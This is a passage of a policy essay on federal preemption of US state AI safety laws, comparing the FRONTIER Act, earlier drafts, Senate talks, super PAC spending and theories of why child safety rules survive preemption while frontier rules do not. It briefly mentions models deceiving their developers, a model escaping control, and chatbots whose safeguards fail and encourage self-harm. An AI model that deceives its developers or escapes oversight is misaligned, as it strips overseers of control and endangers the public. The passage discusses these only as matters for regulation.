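- disclosure of how developers assess and manage catastrophic risk;
- outside audits or verification of that work;
- reporting of safety incidents to government.

It then lists four kinds of state law it does not affect. States could still enforce generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers. They could regulate the use and deployment of AI, including through civil rights and consumer protection law, as long as they didn't impose duties on developers over how they build, test or release models. They could pass laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors" from harm by AI systems, and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI.

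The exception for minors is the clearest in any text so far. It covers laws written for AI, which the White House's March framework did not, and it has no undue burden test like the one that helped defeat the Blackburn–Cruz compromise. But the exception matters less here because section 9 preempts so little state law. A law on companion chatbots usually isn't a law on catastrophic risk, so it would probably survive without an exception. So would AB 2013 and SB 942, the two California laws that the June draft would have displaced.

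The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the clause "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", so states would lose power only over functions the federal government took on. The clause would therefore preempt state frontier laws but spare most other state AI laws.

The word "new" in Section 9 is ambiguous. It could refer to obligations that states create after the bill becomes law, in which case SB 53 would survive because it is already in force. It could also refer to obligations that go beyond the federal ones. The sponsors clearly intend to displace SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, since their summary names all three, but a state could still argue from the text that its law survives.

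The incident clause, by contrast, may cover too much. It applies to "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including the "material failure of a safety mitigation", and doesn't require the incident to be catastrophic. A state might, for example, require AI developers to report cases in which a chatbot's safeguards fail and it encourages a user to commit suicide. The exception for minors would protect such a law if it covered children, but the clause might preempt a law covering adults, even though the victims would be just as easy to identify.

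Section 9 also has no expiry date. The June draft would have taken more from the states, but only for three years.

### Whether federal law replaces or erases a state rule

Federal preemption can either erase a state rule, leaving no binding duty in its place, or replace it with a comparable federal duty. The 2025 moratorium would have erased state AI laws, while the FRONTIER Act mostly replaces the ones it preempts.

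How well the federal rules would replace the state laws depends on the details. This comparison uses the Future of Privacy Forum's account of the state laws and the June draft, and the text of the July bill.

| | State frontier laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | California 15 days; New York and Illinois 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
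| Counts a model deceiving its developer as an incident | Yes | No | Yes, outside tests designed to elicit it and if it shows materially higher catastrophic risk |
| Outside audits | Illinois | Licensed auditors for all large developers | Yearly audit for large developers; licensed verification for very large ones |
| Filings on company ownership | New York and Illinois | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | California $1 million per violation; New York and Illinois $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |
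| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | Yes | No |
| How long preemption lasts | Not applicable | Three years | No end date |

In most rows, the sponsors moved towards the stricter state laws between June and July. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes independent AI auditing, told Capitol Releases that the new bill had "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions". Trahan's critics got much of what they asked for, though the bill still set a ceiling on state regulation.

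*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the sponsors cut all of the June draft's whistleblower protections, which it calls the draft's "best-thought-out provision." The bill would let employees report an incident through a confidential federal channel but wouldn't stop employers from firing them for it. SB 53's own protections might survive, because the bill's section 9 doesn't list whistleblowing among the subjects on which it preempts state law. If so, an employee's protection would still depend on which state they worked in.

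Timing may matter more, because section 9 has no delayed start but many of the federal duties do. If the bill became law on January 1, 2027, and courts read "new" as the sponsors intend, California would lose the power to enforce SB 53's reporting and framework rules that day. The federal channel for incident reports would not have to open until the end of June, and companies would have until January 2028 to publish a federal framework and arrange their first yearly audit. The deadline for hiring a licensed verifier would come a year after the government licensed the first one able to take the work. Reports on new models would be due from the start, and companies would presumably leave their California frameworks online, but for up to a year no government could make them follow those frameworks. Delaying the start of section 9 would fix this.

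The replacement also depends on a federal office that doesn't exist yet. The July bill gives most of the work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write the main regulations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that finding an Under Secretary and setting up an office would use up much of that time, and predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". The office may also be short of money, because the July bill authorises no general funding and lets the Under Secretary charge companies only enough to run the registration scheme. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

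The new Under Secretary could also shrink the law's coverage by issuing regulations that raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. If cheaper training methods let a small company build a dangerous model below the thresholds, the Under Secretary could not extend the law to that company. It is less clear whether a state could regulate the company, because section 9 refers to AI developers in general but the bill defines catastrophic risk by reference to frontier models.

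A court might also strike down some of the federal duties. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a bold bet" to displace named state laws when the federal version "might not survive review". If a court blocked the federal disclosure rules but left section 9 standing, the state laws would remain displaced with no federal disclosure rules in their place. The bill doesn't specify what would happen to section 9 in that case.

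The FRONTIER Act provides for emergency orders and licensed verifiers, which SB 53 does not, and would hold companies to the same duties wherever they were based, so it is still not a disguised moratorium. LawAI had opposed the June draft but thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step". The July bill narrowed preemption and strengthened federal powers. Its main weakness is that states would give up their laws immediately in exchange for duties that a federal office would have to develop and then keep enforcing.

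### The November revision and the four test laws

In November Trahan revised the proposal again, making the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed instead of a limit on what states could require. This would remove most of the risks of a poor federal replacement, because a state could keep enforcing its own law if the federal office was slow or weak.

A federal floor would also remove the companies' main reason to accept audits and emergency orders, which was the promise of a single national standard. They would take on the new federal duties and still have to follow stricter state ones. That may suit safety advocates, but it would give supporters of preemption little reason to vote for a floor.

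The table runs the four test laws through the three House versions.

| Text | ELVIS Act (voice and likeness) | SB 243 (companion chatbots) | Colorado AI Act (discrimination) | SB 53 (frontier safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Survives: concerns imitation of a person, not model development | Probably survives: concerns how companies offer chatbots, though duties that require changes to a model are open to dispute | Partly survives: duties on businesses that use AI are safe, duties on developers less so | Falls for three years, but federal duties replace most of it |
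| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Survives: outside the three subjects | Survives: outside the three subjects, with an exception for minors as well | Survives: outside the three subjects | Falls with no end date, apart perhaps from whistleblower protection, but federal duties replace most of it |
| Trahan's revision, November 2026 | Survives | Survives | Survives | Survives where it is stricter: states may exceed the federal minimum |

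The 2025 moratorium would have preempted SB 53 along with the chatbot and discrimination laws. By July 2026 the sponsors had narrowed the preemption so that it covered only SB 53 among the four laws. A court could still find that one of the surviving laws conflicts with the federal scheme, as in *Geier*.

This fits the hypothesis that catastrophic risk rules are the easiest to trade away, since they are what the states would give up in the narrowest bargain on offer. It also fits nearly the opposite view, that the sponsors chose to preempt state laws on catastrophic risk because it was the one subject on which they were ready to write detailed federal law. The FRONTIER Act left Colorado's discrimination law in place partly because the sponsors had no federal discrimination rules to offer. It would help to know whether the sponsors would have dropped the federal duties or the preemption if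 they had been forced to give up one. Trahan's November revision suggests that she, at least, would rather drop the preemption.

### Child safety and the Senate talks

In June, the White House offered to back child online safety bills as part of a preemption package. Until then, child safety had mostly come into these negotiations as an exception to preemption. Congress could now get federal child safety legislation in return for preemption. A senator who cared about child safety might vote for such a package even if it did nothing about catastrophic risk.

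In the Senate, Ted Cruz was in talks with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Child safety affected their timetable too. To focus on that issue, senators cancelled a planned markup, the committee session at which they would have amended and voted on a bill.

By mid-September, a Senate draft offered federal rules on frontier AI in return for overriding state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that negotiators wanted AI companies to have a duty of care, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to avoid causing harm. They also wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models.

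A general duty of care could do more than the FRONTIER Act for people who have already been hurt, because it need not be limited to catastrophes. The value of this trade to the states depends on how many of their laws the draft would override, and "state AI laws" could mean anything from three frontier statutes to nearly all of them. The talks stalled in September. In October Maria Cantwell, who had led the Democratic opposition to the moratorium, released her own framework.

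### Where the bargain stood in December

After the November midterms, any deal passed in the new Congress would need Democratic support. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, according to Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, who think the result could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. Bills that haven't become law expire with the old Congress, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to introduce it again. The only quick alternative was to attach a deal to a bill that Congress had to pass before the end of the year, as House leaders tried with the defence bill in 2025.

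Axios predicted in June that if Democrats won the House, their party's own AI framework would probably become the basis for federal legislation, and not necessarily Trahan's bipartisan deal. A federal floor, which would leave stricter state laws in place, is now more likely to reach a vote than it was in July. Democrats will also be able to stop a federal ceiling, which would override those laws. But Trump has been asking for "one Federal Standard" since 2025 and can veto a floor, and Democrats would need enough Republican votes to override him.

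## Two explanations: what voters notice and who is organised

There are two main explanations for why proposed federal ceilings on state AI law have usually made some room for child safety laws but none for frontier safety laws. One is salience, meaning how much an issue weighs with voters. Voters pay attention to child safety but not to frontier rules, so legislators protect children and can trade frontier rules away. The other is organisation and cost. Parents and musicians have groups that bargain for them, and AI companies can meet many of their demands cheaply.

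If a rule's survival depends on what voters notice, wider public concern about catastrophic risk should protect frontier rules, but it may do very little if survival depends on organisation and cost.

### The case for salience

The argument has four premises:

1. When voters ignore a subject, business usually gets the rules it wants.
2. When voters care, legislators avoid votes that an opponent could later hold against them.
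3. Voters come to care about a harm once they have someone to blame for it.
4. No AI catastrophe has happened, so there is nobody to blame and few voters pay attention.

If all four are true, a legislator can give up frontier safety rules at little personal risk, but not child safety rules.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business wins when voters aren't paying attention, which he called "quiet politics". He compared fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters cared about the subject, politicians relied on managers for expertise, and managers mostly got what they wanted. Managers had less success on executive pay, which angered voters. Frontier safety rules seem to fit this pattern of quiet politics. Hardly any voter has a view on whether duties should start at 10²⁶ computing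 operations, and the companies know more about the subject than anyone in Congress.

R. Douglas Arnold's *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) explains why attention changes what legislators do. Voters can blame a legislator for a harm only if they notice it, can trace it to something the government did, and can see what their own legislator contributed. Party leaders who want to pass something unpopular therefore try to make this harder, for instance by burying the measure in a large bill. The 2025 moratorium began as a short provision in a budget bill, which gave legislators this kind of cover. Senators lost that cover when the amendment to strike the moratorium made them vote on it by itself. If a chatbot later harmed a child in a state whose law Congress had blocked, an opponent could point to a senator's vote.

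Arnold's theory also suggests that legislators have some reason to protect frontier rules. He thought they worry about how inattentive voters would react if someone later drew their attention to an issue. A senator who votes to end a state's incident reporting law runs a small risk of being attacked for it in a very damaging advertisement after a disaster. But the disaster might come long after the senator has retired, and it would be hard to show that the reporting law could have prevented it.

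Blame also depends on how people explain the cause of a harm. In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (1989), Deborah Stone argued that people treat a hardship as a political problem only once they believe human action caused it. Advocates therefore attribute the harm to carelessness or intent, while their opponents describe it as an accident. Parents who sue over a teenager's suicide can argue that the company chose to build a product children would confide in, and the company can answer that the child got around its safeguards.

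With catastrophic risk, the two sides are arguing about the cause of something that hasn't happened, and the blame could fall on the developer, the person who misuses the model, or a model that has escaped control. In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to stop states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use. That would have settled part of the argument in advance by putting the blame on the user.

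The third premise also assumes that known victims move people more than large numbers do, which psychologists have tested directly.

### Leicht's argument that attention won't help

If voters' attention protects a rule, safety advocates might try to make more people worry about AI. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI politics and is sympathetic to frontier safety rules, argued in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* in late 2025 that this would fail.

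He first observes that voters notice AI where it affects things they already care about. In the preceding months, those were jobs and child safety, but not "any issue closely or obviously related to frontier safety". Politicians respond with bills on those subjects. A group that cares about jobs has no particular reason to back a bill on frontier risks when it could have one only about jobs.

Safety advocates could still try to add frontier AI clauses to another group's popular bill. Leicht expects negotiators to cut such clauses one at a time. Late in the process, a company or a single lawmaker would demand that a clause be removed in exchange for support. The union or child safety group behind the bill would then have to decide whether to risk the whole bill for a clause it didn't ask for.

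A hypothetical example shows how much he is asking of such an ally. Suppose a union thinks its jobs bill has a 60% chance of passing with the frontier clause and 75% without it. Keeping the clause makes sense only if the union values it at least a quarter as much as the rest of the bill, and few unions would.

In Leicht's view, super PACs make this worse. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. He thought Leading the Future, a new super PAC with money from the AI industry, could not defeat a bill with strong public support, but could "pick off single clauses that are not as politically vital". It could also call congressional offices, mention its $100 million and list the groups it would prefer them to avoid. Most offices would have no reason to take the risk for an issue few voters care about. Eventually,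 child safety groups and unions might stop inviting AI safety advocates to meetings for fear of attracting the same lobbyists.

Leicht therefore predicted that rising public concern about AI would not make frontier policy more likely, and that "neither warning shots nor movement-building will suffice". (A warning shot is an AI incident alarming enough to change minds.) The incidents of 2026 have since tested that prediction.

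He recommended a trade before the midterms in which safety advocates would get narrow but strong federal frontier rules and the industry would get preemption of a somewhat wider range of state laws. The June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan came closer to this trade than the FRONTIER Act, which preempts much less.

Leicht's argument rests on leverage as well as salience. Voters' attention decides which bills move, but the frontier clause gets dropped because its supporters have no leverage over the rest of the coalition. One senator with a deciding vote and a strong interest in frontier safety could save it. Even Blackburn put frontier reporting duties in her March draft. The argument also assumes that frontier rules are added to a bill about something else. In the FRONTIER Act they are the whole purpose, so removing them would leave no bill, although the sponsors did drop the whistleblower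 protections.

By April 2026, Leicht was advising advocates to keep frontier rules out of public debate for as long as they could (*Seductive Salience*). He argued that once an issue becomes salient, politicians attach it to whatever voters are already angry about, and the resulting policy is imprecise. That imprecision did no harm in the moratorium fights, because the opposition, which included "everything from artists in Nashville to doomers on War Room" (a right-wing talk show), only had to agree on what it disliked. A good frontier law requires agreement on what to do, and Leicht thought the coalition was already splitting over that.

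Culpepper's work suggests a problem with this advice, because companies usually win quiet negotiations. Leicht replies that frontier safety is not a case of "scrappy NGOs" fighting big tobacco. The safety side has money and good connections in Washington, and companies have reason to settle early if they expect angrier voters later. The quiet deal therefore depends on a credible threat of a public fight. Leicht also admits that delaying the public's say troubles him on democratic grounds. He would give elected officials until about the next presidential election to produce something voters can judge.

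### The case for organisation and cost

In the rival explanation, voters matter little. It begins with Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), which argued that small groups whose members each have a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake, even if the large group's total stake is far bigger.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $50 million a year each, and would reduce risk by an amount worth $10 a year to each of 330 million Americans. The total benefit would be $3.3 billion a year, about thirteen times the cost. Each company would still willingly spend a few million dollars to stop the rule, while few people would give up an evening to defend a $10 benefit. Most would also reason that their own effort makes no difference and that they would benefit anyway if others did the work.

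James Q. Wilson applied the same reasoning to regulation. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or spread over many, and expected a different kind of politics in each case. The table places laws against the five AI harms in his scheme.

| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits go to a few | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight it out. None of the five fits well; a dispute over copyright in training data would | Client politics: the beneficiaries organise and nobody else bothers to object. Deepfakes of performers |
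| Benefits spread over many | Entrepreneurial politics: the rule passes only if someone mobilises the public against organised opposition. Catastrophic risk; chatbot harm to minors | Majoritarian politics: it depends on what most people want. Biased hiring software; job loss |

Several of these placements are debatable. Biased hiring software, for instance, is hard to place because employers and rejected applicants are both numerous, but trade associations represent the employers and civil rights groups represent the applicants. A law on job loss would move to the entrepreneurial cell if it taxed a few AI companies instead of imposing duties on employers in general.

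Chatbot harm to minors falls in the same cell of Wilson's scheme as catastrophic risk because nobody knows which families a new law would benefit. The parents who campaign for chatbot laws are identifiable and intensely motivated, but many have already lost a child, and no new law can help with that. So Wilson's scheme by itself can't explain why politicians treat the two harms so differently. The parents are what he called policy entrepreneurs, people who mobilise a public that wouldn't have organised itself, often with the help of a scandal, so salience is still part of the explanation.

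Preemption reverses who gains and who loses from state frontier laws. A clause that ends those laws is an example of client politics because it gives a large benefit to a few developers, the clients, and takes a small amount of protection from everyone.

Developers who badly want preemption should concede the exceptions that burden them least and satisfy the best organised opponents. Likeness laws fit this well because the music industry is organised, with a powerful base in Tennessee, and a company that sells a general chatbot or a coding tool loses little by refusing to imitate singers. Many child safety rules also burden developers little. Leicht reports in *AI & Child Safety* that, after a teenager's suicide led to a lawsuit, OpenAI introduced parental controls and announced that it would detect users' ages automatically. A law requiring something similar would cost it little more.

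Companies fight when protecting people would cost them more, as xAI did over Minnesota's nudification ban. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a child safety bill that he thought might effectively ban minors from using chatbots.

Even after a frontier rule passes, organised groups might turn it to their own ends. In his 2024 Hyperdimensional essay *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Dean Ball described a hypothetical agency set up to police catastrophic risks from AI models. No catastrophe comes, and the agency needs something to do. Parents start using the same models to teach their children at home, and the teachers' unions want somebody to intervene. Ball expected the agency to do so, because its budget depends on politicians who listen to the unions.

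The hostility to SB 53 is hard to explain by cost, because its publishing and reporting duties are cheap for large developers. The audits and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act could cost them far more. Perhaps developers object less to SB 53 than to the laws that fifty state legislatures might pass after it.

### What the super PACs bought

The 2026 midterms tested Leicht's claim that industry money would scare politicians away from frontier safety. They also showed that catastrophic risk now has organised backers.

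Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and, with its affiliates, raised $125 million by the end of that year, according to NOTUS. Its largest donors were the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million (Sataua, 2026, *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, citing federal filings). The group wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws.

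The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Its nonprofit arm, which Brad Carson helps lead, told Axios in June that it had raised $80 million (*AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic had pledged $20 million of that in February, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Sledge (2026) adds in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave the money on the condition that the nonprofit not spend it on elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

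AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. The table lists some of the contests where the two networks spent heavily or the result was in doubt. The figures come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026).

| Contest | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
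| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), with a pro-data-centre super PAC | None listed | Graham lost |
| Florida 25th District | About $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | About $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Montana 1st District | About $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint conceded |
| Colorado 8th District | None listed | About $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
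| Alabama 2nd District | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary | Marques lost in November |

Voters in the New York primary can't have been punishing support for the RAISE Act, because they chose one of its sponsors over another. This weakens what looks like the best evidence for Leicht. Bores co-wrote the act, and Leading the Future spent more than $8 million to keep him out of Congress. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same law without attracting the same attacks, according to WYSU (2026). Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, was the favourite from the start and had $10 million of help from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

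The spending may still have been meant to warn other politicians, as one observer told Fortune (2026). Both camps claimed to have sent such a warning. Carson told reporters that he would "welcome another fight like Bores", since it had made AI safety more salient. In news coverage reposted by Encode, an AI policy advocacy group, Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, responded that "you only need to spin when you don't succeed".

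After New York, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October, so their high success rates prove little. During the primaries, the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu reposted a count in which 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won and two had yet to face voters, but many were favourites anyway. Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races lost in November. It was a good year for Democrats, so it's hard to credit or blame AI money for much of this.

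The threat has probably weakened, and a congressional office that gets the phone call Leicht described now has less reason to panic. Leicht assumed that offices would remember Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC whose 2024 record had frightened Congress. In 2026 Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026). The crypto industry also spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, but he won.

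He was also too pessimistic about how much the safety side could spend, at least in the Bores race, where Public First outspent its rival by nearly two to one. He was closer to the truth about how widely it could spend. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, by the same primary count.

The election more strongly supports his view of what voters notice. Stan reports that voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the same night. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", attacking her over data centres rather than risks to humanity. Voters were angry mostly about construction, jobs and the industry's power, and money couldn't overcome that anger. A candidate could satisfy them on most of these issues without defending a frontier safety law.

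Money has also complicated the organisation explanation. Olson allowed that a large, scattered group can get what it wants if one member has enough at stake to pay for everybody. Anthropic and a few donors now play a similar role for catastrophic risk. But this base is narrow, and unlike parents' groups, supporters of catastrophic risk rules depend partly on continued funding from a company that the rules would regulate.

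### Whether child safety campaigns carry frontier rules with them

If child safety has the attention and organised support that frontier safety lacks, an alliance between the two causes is an obvious idea. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, from around November 2025, argues for one.

Auditors and legal powers created for child safety audits could later be used to test whether a model helps people build weapons. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, wanted AI products tested before children use them, as car seats are. An early version of AB 1064 would have required developers to put their products through a safety audit. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's lives online at the London School of Economics, favours rules on how companies design products over rules on each separate harm, partly because design rules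 would cover dangers nobody has thought of yet.

Weiss also said the focus on children had "caused safety to become a conversation in AI", whereas politicians had previously talked mainly about beating China. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First makes a similar argument in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. He thinks people who worry about their daily lives can also worry about extinction, and that the first concern may get them to listen to warnings about extinction.

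Leicht's essay on child safety works as a reply to Transformer, though he did not write it as one. He expects the industry to steer politicians towards narrow measures such as age checks, which children evade by lying about their age or borrowing an account. These measures still help companies, which can blame the child, the parents or the school after the next tragedy. They also use up the public's attention, because politicians can say they have dealt with the problem.

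In that essay, Leicht called the concern about children a rare opportunity to write broader rules on how persuasive AI systems treat everyone. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, told Transformer that separate laws for separate risks could leave gaps. Both would rather have child safety inside a general framework, and they differ from the more hopeful campaigners mainly over whether politicians will write broad rules when narrow ones are available and popular.

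So far there is some evidence for each view. The White House framework, which includes age checks but no duties on catastrophic risk, is the narrow outcome Leicht feared. The Senate draft of September 2026, as reported, was much closer to what Transformer's sources hoped for, but the talks stalled. Transformer cites a survey in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of the industry's growth. That doesn't settle the question, because the survey doesn't measure how much the issue matters to them, and an age check might be enough to satisfy them.

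### Cases that separate the two explanations

Most of the preemption record fits both explanations. Child safety laws have voters' attention, organised supporters and often a low cost to developers. Frontier rules have much less voter attention and organised support. Under either explanation, we would expect drafters to spare child safety laws but not frontier rules. More useful cases are those where voters notice a harm but the groups concerned about it are poorly organised, or the reverse, or where the cost to industry is unusual for that kind of harm.

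| Case | Expected if salience decides | Expected if organisation and cost decide |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety rule that is expensive for developers | Legislators pass it and spare it from preemption | Developers get it blocked or watered down |
| Frontier rule that is cheap for developers | Legislators give it up easily, since no voter will notice | Developers don't spend much effort on removing it |
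| Likeness laws for performers | Easy to trade away, since few voters are performers | The music industry gets an exception |
| Rules on large-scale job loss | Protected, since many voters are worried | Neglected, since people who were never hired have no group and employers would pay |
| Frightening AI incident without victims | Frontier rules gain if voters notice | Little changes unless the incident brings in new allies or money |

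The organisation explanation fits likeness laws somewhat better than the explanation based on what voters notice. The Blackburn–Cruz text listed these laws, and the White House framework suggested a federal law on digital replicas, though the December order didn't mention likeness laws among its exceptions. Organisation also better explains why the White House left job loss out of its framework even though voters were worried about it. But partisanship could explain that omission equally well, along with the hostility to Colorado's discrimination law.

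Expensive child safety rules support each explanation in part. Minnesota's legislators voted almost unanimously for the nudification ban, as one would expect if they feared voters. The company with the most to lose then went to court, where voters have less influence, and the Justice Department supported it. What voters notice may therefore explain how legislators vote better than it explains what happens to a law afterwards. A fairer test would compare many bills, including failed ones, and check whether the kind of harm or the cost to industry better predicts which pass.

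SB 53, a frontier rule that costs large developers little, is the hardest case for the organisation explanation because the industry's allies have kept proposing to displace it anyway. If the objection is really to stricter laws that might follow, the explanation still holds, but it becomes harder to test because nobody can read the expected cost of those laws from the text of SB 53.

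## Whether catastrophic risk rules belong to the states, to Washington or to nobody yet

Voter attention and money from organised groups may explain how legislators treat frontier safety rules, but they don't show whether legislators are making a mistake. Some opponents of these rules think governments shouldn't regulate catastrophic risk until there is better evidence of it. Others want the federal government to regulate it, and a third group wants states to keep the power to go further than Congress. If the first group is right, better campaigning for frontier rules would only help keep bad laws in place.

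### Waiting for evidence

The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, says in *Free to Prosper* that fear of "highly speculative risks" drives much of the AI debate. It wants Congress to act only where existing laws have been shown to fall short. NetChoice similarly favours rules about specific, real outcomes over rules about AI tools, because cyber theft and many other possible harms are already illegal. NetChoice attributes this approach to Jay Obernolte and other members of a House AI task force, though Obernolte has since sponsored two texts that regulate catastrophic risk.

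The James Madison Institute, another free-market think tank, makes the related argument that AI has no single set of risks. It says a model that helps radiologists read scans raises different questions from one that writes social media posts. The institute would leave each use to the agency that already oversees that field, and it compares a single AI rulebook to regulating power stations and toasters together.

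Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a better version of the case in May 2026. The month before, Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and the White House had begun to consider reviewing models before release. Londoño accepted that newer models would carry additional risks. But he worried that a government that tightens its rules after every advance will keep tightening them, and may stifle the technology "before its benefits are fully understood". This argument works even if the risks are real, so it is harder to dismiss than the claim that they are science fiction.

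The main reply is that waiting for proof works only when the early injuries are small enough to learn from. When a defective car hurts a few people, investigators find the fault and the law changes. But a technology with a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. A safe technology would get through them too, so regulators would learn very little from those ten years about whether the technology was safe. Existing law doesn't solve this problem, because it mostly acts after the harm, and a company can't pay more in damages than it is worth.

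*For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (Salib, 2025) addressed people who accept that AI could cause a mass-casualty disaster but oppose each bill meant to prevent one. Salib, a law professor sceptical of most AI regulation, thought their objections to New York's RAISE Act were often correct. The bill had vague terms and the state had limited money to enforce it, but nearly every law has those faults. If the bill failed, he expected a worse law or none at all, and he thought waiting four years for a friendlier administration was far too long given the pace of AI.

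This reply doesn't justify every rule, since someone can imagine a catastrophe for any technology. Regulators need some evidence short of a disaster, such as incident reports or tests of what a model can do. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require companies to produce that evidence, which is a problem for anyone who wants evidence before rules. The argument for waiting is much stronger against a power to suspend models, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act, than against a duty to report what went wrong.

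Claims about the costs of regulation also need evidence. In late 2025 Bullock called fears that states would overregulate AI "currently speculative" because the state laws then in force put no significant burden on developers. He conceded that early rules can lock a technology into a bad path, which is a reason for caution about federal rules as well as state ones.

### The case for a single federal rule

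Obernolte has argued that the federal government should "go first and define where the lanes are", according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). Congress would decide which parts of AI policy are interstate commerce, and states could "go innovate" in the rest. He called the 2025 moratorium "a messaging amendment" and said he never expected it to get out of committee. By February 2026 he wanted one bill to contain both federal rules and preemption.

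He and Lori Trahan argued for their June draft in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They wrote that companies build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty, so the risks "don't stop at state lines", and that "protections that depend on your zip code are not enough".

The argument that protection shouldn't depend on a person's zip code fits chatbot rules better than frontier rules. A teenager in Texas gets no help from a California law on how chatbots must treat Californians. But if SB 53 makes a developer more careful about biological weapons, it protects Texans as much as Californians. Where protection does vary by state, a federal minimum would fix that while leaving states free to require more, so Obernolte and Trahan need another reason to justify a ceiling.

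One reason is that a single state can end up deciding for everyone. An essay in Lawfare compares AI with pork. When California set standards for the pork sold there, farmers could in theory raise some pigs to those standards and sell the rest elsewhere. A developer can't divide up a training run like that, so a state's rule about training becomes a rule for the whole country, including people who can't vote for that state's legislature. Dean Ball and Alan Rozenshtein, whom Salib quotes, object that one state's view of the right trade-off "may not be representative of the country as a whole".

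This objection is serious against a state law on how companies train models, but much weaker against SB 53, which leaves companies to choose their own safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought model development was the strongest case for federal regulation, but found no state about to set national policy by itself. It also saw some value in letting states experiment with transparency rules for a while.

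The other reason is the "patchwork", meaning the cost of obeying many different state laws at once. Erin Houchin, a supporter of the June draft, warned against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws" in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). The previous November, the R Street Institute had predicted an "onslaught" of confusing state rules.

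The patchwork of state frontier safety laws has so far been mild. Salib wrote in June 2025 that one state law can't be a patchwork, and that other states would find it easier to copy a good law than to invent an incompatible one. Three states have since passed frontier laws, and they did largely copy. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the transparency provisions in New York and Illinois "substantially identical" to California's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared six state bills with international rules and found that all of them rely on a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The most demanding ideas tended to drop out. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but none of the newer bills in California, New York,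 Illinois or Michigan requires this.

Illinois still differs from California and New York in requiring outside audits, while the other two only ask companies to disclose whether they use them. A developer can often comply with several laws by meeting the strictest, for instance by reporting every incident within 72 hours. This approach is harder when states define an incident or a covered model differently, because lawyers then have to check each case against each statute. With fifty such laws, that checking would be a nuisance even if no single law were severe.

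In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Weinberg defends the variety among state laws because independent legislatures try ideas that a single regulator never would. For example, New York and California dropped the audit requirement from their bills before passage, but Illinois kept it, and a version of it then appeared in the federal bill.

### Bullock's argument from federal capacity

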